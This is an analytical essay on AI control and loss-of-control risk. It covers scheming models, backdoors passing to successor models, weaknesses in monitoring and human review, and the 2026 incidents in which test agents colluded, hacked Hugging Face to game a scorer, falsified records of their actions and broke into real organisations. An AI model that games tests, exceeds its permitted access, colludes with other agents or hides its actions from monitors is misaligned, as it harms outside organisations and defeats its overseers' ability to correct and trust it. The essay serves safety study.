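# Does AI control reduce loss-of-control risk to a lab security problem?

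## What AI control covers and what counts as losing control

AI control is research on preventing unacceptable outcomes from an AI system even if the system is misaligned and tries to subvert its safeguards. A system is misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developer intends. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, made the original case for AI control. They were concerned about scheming, in which an AI deliberately and secretly pursues goals its developer does not want, including by working against the developer's safeguards. Since no current technique can confirm that a capable model is not scheming, control researchers assume that it might be and ask what harm it could do despite the safeguards.

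Critics and defenders of AI control disagree about whether loss of control, roughly the prospect that people stop directing AI systems and cannot easily recover, reduces to a security problem at a few AI companies, or "labs". Critics accept that a scheming model would be dangerous, but object that control covers only this danger, inside one company. They say it leaves out the many organisations that use AI models, the models that anyone can download, and gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence that needs no scheming. Defenders reply that events inside a leading developer may settle the outcome before those other dangers become serious.

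How well a developer can monitor and stop a model depends on who uses it and where it runs. A trained model consists of weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training. The developer is the company that trains the model and holds its weights, while a deployer is any organisation or person that puts a model to work, whether or not it trained the model. In internal deployment, the developer uses its own model inside the company, often before or without a public release, and can watch everything the model does and switch it off. With API access, outsiders send requests to the model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights and runs the computation. The developer sees the requests and can close an account, but it has little view of what customers do with the answers. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run or alter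 the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can neither watch nor stop that copy.

### The model as an untrusted insider

In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, the aim of control is for a company's safety measures to "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes, even if the AIs are misaligned" and trying to defeat those measures. Greenblatt and Shlegeris contrast this with alignment, which for their purposes means ensuring that the model does not scheme. They use "scheming" a little more narrowly than many writers, for models that choose their actions to maximise their chance of eventually seizing power. If a company pursues both control and alignment, a schemer causes a catastrophe only if both fail.

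The second line follows ordinary corporate security. At a company that takes security seriously, the security team lists the plausible attackers, including outside hackers and compromised staff, contractors and customers. It does not try to prove every employee loyal. For each kind of attacker, the team argues that certain properties will hold even if the attacker follows the best strategy available. One such property is that the weights stay on the company's servers. Greenblatt and Shlegeris want developers to add their own models to the list of attackers.

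To test the arrangement, a red team (people whose job is to attack it) searches for ways the model could cause an unacceptable outcome, and the developer estimates how likely such an attempt would be to succeed. Catching the model counts as a success for the developer, because proof of serious misalignment would make a shutdown far more likely. This procedure is attractive because it depends on what a model can do, whereas judging alignment requires knowing a model's goals, and a scheming model has every reason to behave well during the tests.

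Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe Google DeepMind's plan to apply this thinking to AI agents used inside Google. These agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and the company treats them as potential insider threats, much as it would treat a rogue employee with access to the office. Other AI systems review an agent's reasoning and actions and can block a harmful step. In a talk to security specialists, *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, Shlegeris stated the general design rule that crucial safeguards should hold up against AIs that are "actively and carefully attempting to subvert them".

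The comparison with a disloyal employee is imperfect, and it understates the risk in one respect. *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* points out that an AI, like an employee, probably needs broad, fine-grained access to do its job, but that the potential adversaries, like outside attackers, may outnumber the defenders. A company's existing defences against human insiders or outsiders will therefore not fully carry over to AI.

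Greenblatt and Shlegeris observe that before AI control, technical researchers worried about scheming had mostly worked on alignment or conflated it with control. That work naturally focused on the model itself, including what goals it would have and how training might shape them. A control researcher also has to know who reviews the model's work, which systems it is allowed to access, how fast a person can intervene, and whether anyone acts on an alarm. Because these conditions can differ between companies, the same model can be acceptably safe in one and unsafe in another.

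However, this enlargement usually stops at the company's boundary. Redwood's examples of an unacceptable outcome are a model that copies its weights out of the company and a model that hacks the company's data centre, and company staff are the ones who watch and limit the model. The idea doesn't require this boundary. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge deployers in high-stakes settings, such as government agencies and their contractors, to treat AI models as insider risks too, since the models have authorised access to classified information, protected networks and cleared personnel. This extends the method beyond the developer, but only to organisations that have a security office and the power to revoke access. Other research stays within the company but covers more than the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control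 Risk* (2026), for example, applies safety engineering methods to a developer's procedures.

### Three accounts of loss of control

Whether any of this addresses the danger depends on what the danger is, and writers on loss of control disagree about that. Suppose a society willingly hands most of its decisions to AI systems. The systems set hospital budgets, grant planning permission, choose whom to hire and draft the laws. They obey people, don't scheme or conceal anything, and would stop if told to. After thirty years, few people could do the work themselves. Writers would disagree about whether this society has lost control.

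The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the AI evaluator Apollo Research pointed out that this left open whether a case counted if recovery was possible but very difficult and expensive. The new definition includes such cases.

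Bengio and colleagues write that such a scenario can occur only if AI systems have the capability to undermine human control and a propensity to use it, and people deploy them where they have the opportunity. The obedient systems lack the propensity. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues also limit their chapter to "active" loss of control, as distinct from a "passive" kind in which wide adoption undermines human control through over-reliance on AI. The willing society has lost control passively, if at all, and they partly cover similar scenarios under the separate heading of risks to human autonomy.

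The same definition can lead to the opposite conclusion. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts it verbatim and then divides recoverable incidents into adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, which arise from the structure of the wider system. The accidental incidents include gradual disempowerment, such as when a population depends on AI for so long that it loses survival skills or can no longer decide collectively to switch the systems off. The two readings differ over the word "anyone". A minister who has the authority to stop the systems, but knows that the hospitals would fail within a week, is formally in control. The definition doesn't specify whether formal control is enough. Gruetzemacher's remedy for accidental cases is a set of automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt a stock exchange,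 which suits fast interactions between AI agents better than a dependence that took thirty years to form.

Stix and colleagues approached the question through the literature. They reviewed 130 works and looked for passages that told or argued in detail how an AI could bring about some outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, and twelve of these were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then placed the twelve on two axes: severity, which covers how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. Economic loss stood in for both, on a logarithmic scale:

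score = 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of one dollar scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, the level of the extinction scenarios, scores 100. The researchers derived three degrees from the result.

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm and are easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion, a score of 62. It comes from the $1 billion line that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 for cyberattacks of national significance, which Stix and colleagues adjusted for inflation. A coding system that wiped a company's production database, against explicit instructions to change nothing, falls here.
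- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the twelve scenarios belong here, among them one in which an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal until they take the systems offline, with a slow recovery.
- **Strict loss of control** covers maximally severe and permanent events, human extinction above all. The remaining four scenarios belong here.

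Stix and colleagues reserve the name "loss of control" for the bounded and strict degrees. This usefully corrects looser usage, such as that in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that wording would cover the wiped database. The measurement behind the scheme is weaker than the scheme itself, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes, severity and persistence. They also concede that the boundaries are inexact.

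For the willing society, the method matters more than the categories. Stix and colleagues put human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature, and it would be hard to assess with a method that measures damage in economic terms. The society may grow richer in each of the thirty years, and it would then have no economic loss and not rank even as a deviation. Yet its condition might also be permanent and rule out most of what humanity could have become, and their criterion for the strict degree is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They do accept that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment at which it happened.

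Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin with the people and leave the machine for later. Much of the literature, they complain, discusses the loss of control without first establishing what control is. On their definition it is the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. The qualifications exclude the sunrise, which will happen whatever anyone does, and a win in an honest lottery, which nobody can reliably bring about. Whoever sets the goals, be it a person, a company, a state or humanity as a whole, needs four things:

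- the ability to set goals and to change them later;
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics;
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and those of the whole.

Control in this sense is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a government may keep control while a town loses it. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court.

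Under their definition, a society that willingly delegates to AI has not necessarily lost control. If obedient systems reliably deliver what people ask for, those people are in control, perhaps more than earlier generations were. They start to lose control when they can no longer change what they ask for or tell whether they have received it. Chin and colleagues cite experimental evidence that delegation can wear down ability. People who had practised fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems after losing it, against 73% for people who had never had one. Governing is very different from solving fraction problems, and the experiment doesn't show whether a society could relearn what it had forgotten, but it is relevant to how delegation might erode control. Chin and colleagues expect that humanity would often lose control through an accumulation of local delegations,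 many of them rational when people made them.

A drawback of this breadth is that the term covers many ordinary institutional failures, since loss of control as they define it has long been possible and requires nothing near superintelligence. They also leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two observers could agree on every fact about the willing society and still disagree about whether it is in control.

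Part of the dispute about AI control is therefore about definitions. Someone who counts only active loss excludes societies that give up control willingly, so security at the developer covers a larger share of what remains. For someone who follows Chin and colleagues, no safeguard at a developer could cover every kind of loss of control, because people could lose the ability to set their own course through a perfectly obedient model that passes every control test. Definitions don't settle the whole dispute, because on any of the three accounts, a scheming model running in a ministry or on a stranger's hardware could bring about loss of control outside the company that trained it.

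### Scope, priority and sufficiency

To ask whether control turns loss of control into a lab security problem is to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The claim that control research studies little besides scheming inside a developer fairly describes the founding work. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a model that may be sabotaging it as control, but not getting useful research out of a model that isn't scheming, however unreliable its work. Practice has become looser. *Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats* proposes that developers use control evaluations to bound the risk from a model's worst behaviour in general, which would include models that scheme only intermittently and models that acquired harmful goals from poisoned training data. Shah and Flynn report that researchers at Google analysed a million coding-agent tasks and found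 that most of the flagged events came from agents that had misinterpreted something or were overeager to achieve the user's goal. A monitor designed to catch schemers evidently catches more ordinary failures too, though this finding is no evidence of how well it would catch a competent schemer. None of these extensions covers a downloaded model whose owner chooses not to monitor it, or a society in which the AI does nothing that a monitor should flag.

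The priority claim is that most of the avoidable risk comes from AI scheming inside a developer. It is limited to avoidable risk because a larger danger elsewhere may still be a worse target for the next year's research. Greenblatt and Shlegeris rest much of their case on tractability. They argue that developers need no fundamental breakthrough to control early transformative AI, the first systems able to speed up research greatly, and that control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment. One can accept both points without believing that most of the risk comes from scheming inside a developer. Critics who expect most of the danger to come from later, stronger systems reject the priority claim, as do those who worry chiefly about gradual disempowerment.

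Control is sufficient only if solving it would leave little risk, and its leading proponents agree with critics that it is not. Shlegeris has described control as a tractable line of research that should be a substantial part of the whole effort, but not a complete plan. Redwood Research says the approach will not work for arbitrarily powerful AIs. It relies on people and weaker, more trusted models to check the strongest model's work, and at some point the gap in ability becomes too wide for that. Even before then, control gives only partial assurance. If a developer's evaluations put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would guess that the true chance, if the models do scheme, is more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluations may be faulty.

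The main advocates of control never claimed that it addresses open weights, so a critic who shows that it doesn't has not refuted them. The two sides disagree about how much priority control should get, and about whether it could be enough under certain conditions. Defenders hope that a developer which keeps control of its first very capable systems can use them to make later systems safe, strengthen security elsewhere and help governments enforce agreements. If that works, some of the other routes to loss of control may never open, and if it fails badly enough, those routes may hardly matter. The argument assumes, as a matter of fact and not of definition, that what one company does internally with its own models can decide the outcome for everyone else.

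## How AI used inside its developer could decide the outcome

How a company uses its own models could affect everyone else because those models help build their successors. Developers already use their newest systems to write research code, prepare training data and test the next model. If one of those systems were scheming, it might pass its misalignment on to a stronger successor and hide that it had done so. The decisive mistake would then have happened months before a public release. This is the strongest argument for concentrating on the developer, but it depends on several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

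### The strongest models go to work inside first

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do their job is very valuable internally. A company that automates its research early can pull further ahead of its competitors, which gives it a reason to keep its best systems from customers, perhaps for as long as it uses them. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version sold to customers.

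Three months earlier, in January 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had described the danger of this period in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The paper criticises safety policies that centre on testing a model just before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still on the company's servers. Someone may steal the weights, or an employee may misuse a model that the public doesn't know exists. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended, and could sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's hardware, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm during the preceding months of internal use. Even if the company cancels the release, the weights still exist and could be stolen.

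METR still thought pre-release tests were probably necessary, since they can prevent much of the misuse by customers. It wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, secure the weights before developing anything stronger, and monitor their internal agents. Even if a developer could prove that all its models were aligned, it would still have to guard against theft of the weights and misuse by staff before release.

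### From one model to the next

The claim that a flaw could pass between models is based on how developers now use existing models to train and test new ones. Earlier models generate and filter some of the training data and supply some of the reward signal, the scores that steer the new model towards good answers. During testing, other models create some of the test scenarios and summarise the findings.

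A misaligned model with these jobs could corrupt the training data or scores, or quietly hold back alignment research, so that its successor is also misaligned or contains a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off). It could also spoil the successor's tests, so that the developer misses the problem and gives the successor the same jobs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "misalignment cycle". Each generation would be more capable than the last and would probably have more important work, so a flaw that did little harm in a model that tidied code could do serious harm in one that designed the training. The cycle could start with agents that do only part of the work under weakening supervision, even if no AI can yet improve itself without human help.

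There is good evidence that the testing stage is vulnerable. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in regular use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The evidence that a model in ordinary use could pass its own misalignment to a successor is much weaker. Pistillo and colleagues support this claim with threat models, which are reasoned accounts of how it might happen, and present no actual case.

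### Why release may be too late

In *Beware delaying public deployment* (mid-2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reduces the argument to two repeating steps. First, a company uses an AI internally to develop a more capable one, "AI++". Second, the company releases AI++ to the public. If AI++ has both the desire and the ability to take over, it does so. Otherwise, the company puts it to work internally and the first step begins again.

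Lifland thinks the release of an AI is the wrong place for a check, even though the catastrophe happens afterward, because the released AI's goals depend on the goals of the AI that built it. He illustrates this with *AI 2027*, his group's fictional scenario, in which a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By that December, the heads of the company and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, years after anyone could have intervened. The scenario shows how the order of events could matter, but it isn't evidence that they will happen in that order. A takeover on behalf of a few people could also happen this way, if the internal AI were loyal to them and built a successor with the same loyalty.

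Lifland agrees that people could in theory refuse to release a dangerous model, but doubts that this would work in practice. A model capable of taking over might appear safe, or outmanoeuvre its opponents in the political struggle over its release. It would also be extremely useful, and competitors would be close behind, so its developer would be under pressure to release it. The model might also escape, or someone might steal it. These obstacles all depend on the model already being far beyond people in some respects, which is a reason to intervene earlier, while the models doing the research are still weak enough for people to check.

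Lifland argues that if a company keeps a finished model from the public until it passes testing, but meanwhile uses it for research, the delay only widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else can see. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The company began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released the model to the public four months later. Lifland judges that Mythos posed no significant risk of global catastrophe, so the delay brought little safety. It also gave the public less chance to understand what AI could do and kept outside researchers from using the model for safety work. He recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use. When models are close to automating AI research entirely, he would have companies release them publicly before using them for internal research.

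He calls the recommendation tentative and raises substantial objections to it himself. Public models can help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and he accepts that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term. He finds the effect over one to five years unclear, because public access also helps defenders. He thinks the biggest drawback of early release may be that other companies can use the model for their own AI research or train their models on its answers, which speeds everyone up and shortens the leader's lead. Delaying a release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use, and he asks people who support delay for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

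The shortened lead is a problem for anyone who wants the leading developer to use its head start to be careful. It also isn't clear that the Mythos delay made anything worse. The example shows that a gap of several months can exist, but Lifland's view of the harm it did depends on his judgement of what outsiders would have done with the model. His reasoning better supports checks before internal use, which METR had already recommended and which don't require early release.

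### How much work developers have handed over

This would not matter much if AI did little of the research. Pistillo and colleagues call the step-by-step delegation of AI research to AI agents the "handoff", and distinguish between doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. The handoff is complete when agents develop their successors without humans directing, doing, reviewing or authorising the work. Pistillo and colleagues collected most of the figures below from the companies' own publications. The earliest figure for code comes from The Decoder, and the earlier one for OpenAI comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

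| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Original source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 90%, November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time | None given | About 30,000, August 2026 | Anthropic |
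| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1, reported September 2026 | 5.7, reported November 2026 | OpenAI |

The code figure is the least informative, because someone still has to decide what to build. The Decoder noted that Anthropic itself regards lines of code as an imperfect measure. The company called an eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

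The rise from under 1% to 26% in the share of work that Claude "leads" is more informative. It comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which uses a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least "collaborates", which means it does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

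The company built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude then investigated how staff and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Using Claude for these steps is no reason to think the number is wrong, but it would make the index a poor way to detect a model that deliberately understated its role. The average can also hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, which is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report each type of work separately.

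Companies have a strong incentive to go further, which Pistillo and colleagues explain with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast as people, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents do 90% of the work a hundred times as fast as people, the whole process speeds up only about ninefold, because people still do the other tenth at the old pace. If agents do 99%, it speeds up about fiftyfold. Handing over the last few tasks therefore adds the most speed, and at present those tasks include review and decisions, which keep people in control. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make such sessions about five times as fast.

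The rest of the research may not divide as cleanly, because experiments also need computing power. But the formula still explains why a company could weaken its own oversight without deciding that oversight was unimportant.

### What people still read

Review has moved to AI faster than decisions have. At Anthropic an automated system examines agents' transcripts, the records of what they did, and flags one or two in every thousand. That comes to roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues worked out what this implies:

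- If 100,000 flags are one or two in every thousand transcripts, the agents produce between 50 million and 100 million transcripts a week.
- People read 50 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts, or 0.05%.
- They read between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of all transcripts, at most one in a million.

The figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. OpenAI's reporting from March 2026 implies that its system escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding agents' work for review. This is a larger share than Anthropic's, although the two companies may count differently.

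Reading so small a fraction doesn't prove that the oversight is bad. Automated systems pick out the 50 transcripts as the highest-priority cases, and a second monitor checks every action on the platform before it takes effect. According to Mint, this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August 2026. But people see almost nothing that the automated monitors fail to select. If the monitors share the blind spots of the agents they watch, or collude with them, human readers offer little protection.

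Nobody has published a good test of those readers. Apollo has planted failures in agents' transcripts to find out what the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable test of the people who read after the monitors. They propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security does something similar when it adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

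Pistillo and colleagues also worry about sudden surges in flags. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear. A company would surely assign more people in an emergency, as they accept, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

### Where the chain can break

People still make the most important decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, staff set the broad direction of research and senior people approve large training runs and releases, which makes decision-making the least advanced part of the handoff to AI. Misaligned agents trying to steer the research would have to act through these people, who could refuse.

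How much protection this gives depends on whether those people form their own judgement. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with the agents chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Still, a signature from someone who has read only an agent's summary is weak evidence that a human made the decision.

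Agents are also still unreliable at much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, gives a rate of 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and evaluates models. A flaw could pass to a successor through that work, but people evidently still do or correct much of it. OpenAI's specialists also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The protection from human involvement may not last, since the success rate on short tasks doubled in seven months.

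The model itself must also be misaligned, be able to hide it, and pass its misalignment on to its successor. Pistillo and colleagues see a "significant chance" that a company will eventually hand its research to a misaligned agent, but they give no number. Passing on misalignment may be hard, because developers don't yet have a reliable way to give a model the goals they choose, and a scheming model trying to give a successor its own goals would face the same problem while having to work in secret. It could more easily sabotage the developer's attempt at alignment and leave the successor with some other set of bad goals. That would be just as dangerous for people, but the scheming model would have less reason to try it because it would gain less.

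The cycle also continues only if the flaw passes undetected to each new model. If the chance of that were 80% each time, the flaw would last through three generations about half the time and through five about a third of the time. A constant 80% probably understates the risk, since later models should be better at hiding the flaw and fewer people would be looking for it. But the developer needs to catch the flaw only once, provided it then acts on the finding.

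Lifland also concedes that an AI needs more capability to take over directly from inside a company than it does after a public release. A misaligned model might therefore be in a strong position inside the company but still need a release, an escape or human helpers to cause the most harm. Safeguards at the company's boundary and beyond it could still help prevent that. What happens while AI is used only internally could determine the goals of later systems, but those systems might still fail to achieve them.

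Estimates of how soon this could happen also differ. Pistillo and colleagues report that developers expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that influential forecasts greatly overestimate the length of task that AI can manage in real research. He argues that in OpenAI's own data, the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the cycle would start later, and other routes to loss of control would have more time to develop first. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

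Developers also choose whether to complete the handoff. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that, given the uncertainty about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". OpenAI says it doesn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Neither statement specifies which decisions will stay with people once delegating them becomes profitable. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for "certain decisions" but hasn't named them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions they will never delegate, and to disclose any case in which an agent made one anyway.

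### Late action, missing owners and worn safeguards

Even if the period of internal use does decide the outcome, better monitoring and security might not be enough to get through it safely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considers an ordinary setting in which a developer's software engineers use an AI coding agent. It assumes the usual safeguards are in place, including secured weights, automated monitoring, restricted permissions and human review of code. The researchers looked for ways people could still lose the ability to halt or reverse the agent's changes in time. They worked from public documents and modelled a generic company.

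One of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats the company as a hierarchy of controllers that send commands down and receive information back. It can expose failures in which every part works as designed. For example, the safety team may correctly use its authority to stop an agent, but only after the agent has done the damage, because the alarm sat in a queue or approving the shutdown took too long. In one case that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after that.

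The monitors the researchers studied examined an agent's work after a session ended, so a warning could arrive when the code was already in use. Anthropic's monitor that checks actions before the agent takes them should shorten this delay, at least for dangers visible in a single action.

A second method is to examine who is responsible for what. In the companies' published safety frameworks and related public material, the researchers found four important tasks with no named owner: maintaining the rules on access, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting a system. They found someone with the authority to expand a model's deployment but nobody with the matching authority to reduce it. The researchers don't claim that these jobs are unassigned, since companies may have assigned them without saying so. But outsiders cannot check, and if a job has no owner,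 staff might not know who may act on an alarm.

The third method, Functional Resonance Analysis, traces how ordinary work weakens safeguards. Staff grant an exception to a permission rule because a deadline is close. They remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. Code changes increase while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures drive them all, so they weaken control at the same time. A new model can also suddenly create a gap in monitoring if the company has tuned its monitors to the old one.

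Agents' work also changes the standards people use to judge it. As agents write more of the code, tests and documentation, people come to see their habits as normal, and any systematic bias enters the tests that should catch it. Reviewers usually read an agent's explanation alongside its code, and tend to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. One generation's errors then shape the checks on the next, much as in the misalignment cycle, but without any AI scheming.

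The researchers didn't confirm that these problems occur at any real company. Functional Resonance Analysis should draw on observation of how people work, but public documents describe how the work is supposed to go. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it cannot predict how an agent would deliberately exploit a weakness. Still, a schemer would benefit from all of these problems without having to create them.

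Most of the remedies are managerial or regulatory. The researchers want companies to track how long they take to act on an alarm, how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated and whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of code. They also want companies to publish summaries and give the full data confidentially to an outside auditor, because one-off descriptions of a company's safeguards cannot show whether those safeguards have weakened over time.

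## The 2026 break-outs from company tests and the rules that applied

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Until then, the case for treating loss of control as a lab security problem had rested mostly on threat models and scenarios. These incidents provide some direct evidence, though they don't all support the same conclusion.

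### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, known as a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among the 198 unsolved ones.

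METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. Their apparent motive was to cheat on a test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online. The attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained the flags.

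The agents knowingly worked around restrictions and studied how to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents' behaviour was not scheming in the narrow sense that Greenblatt and Shlegeris use, since nothing METR describes looks like a plan to seize power. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, while others recognised that it was outside their task and joined anyway.

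METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and Greenblatt, who was on contract from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and its response to the incident was out of scope. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. An internal team noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, the security team discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. It took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the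 tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response had not realised that the agents were communicating with one another, and the agents were in contact again on 8 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. On 19 July OpenAI's agents, some of them running a different unreleased model, gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers. That set off another alert, and this time the staff stopped the tests. On 20 July OpenAI connected the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and it announced this the next day. The events of 19 July harmed no one outside OpenAI, but a misaligned model would also need access to a developer's research network to tamper with its successor. OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to their attempts to pass the tests and reports no aim of tampering with a successor.

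Better safeguards inside the company would probably have prevented most of this. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may overstate what monitors would have caught at the time, since the company has improved them with hindsight. The alert of 27 June is better evidence, because a tool raised it at the time and people decided not to act. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

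### Anthropic's models and the outside testers

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

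All four cases occurred in tests built by Irregular, an outside security firm. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation, which was a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models then behaved quite differently:

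- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems ran. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.
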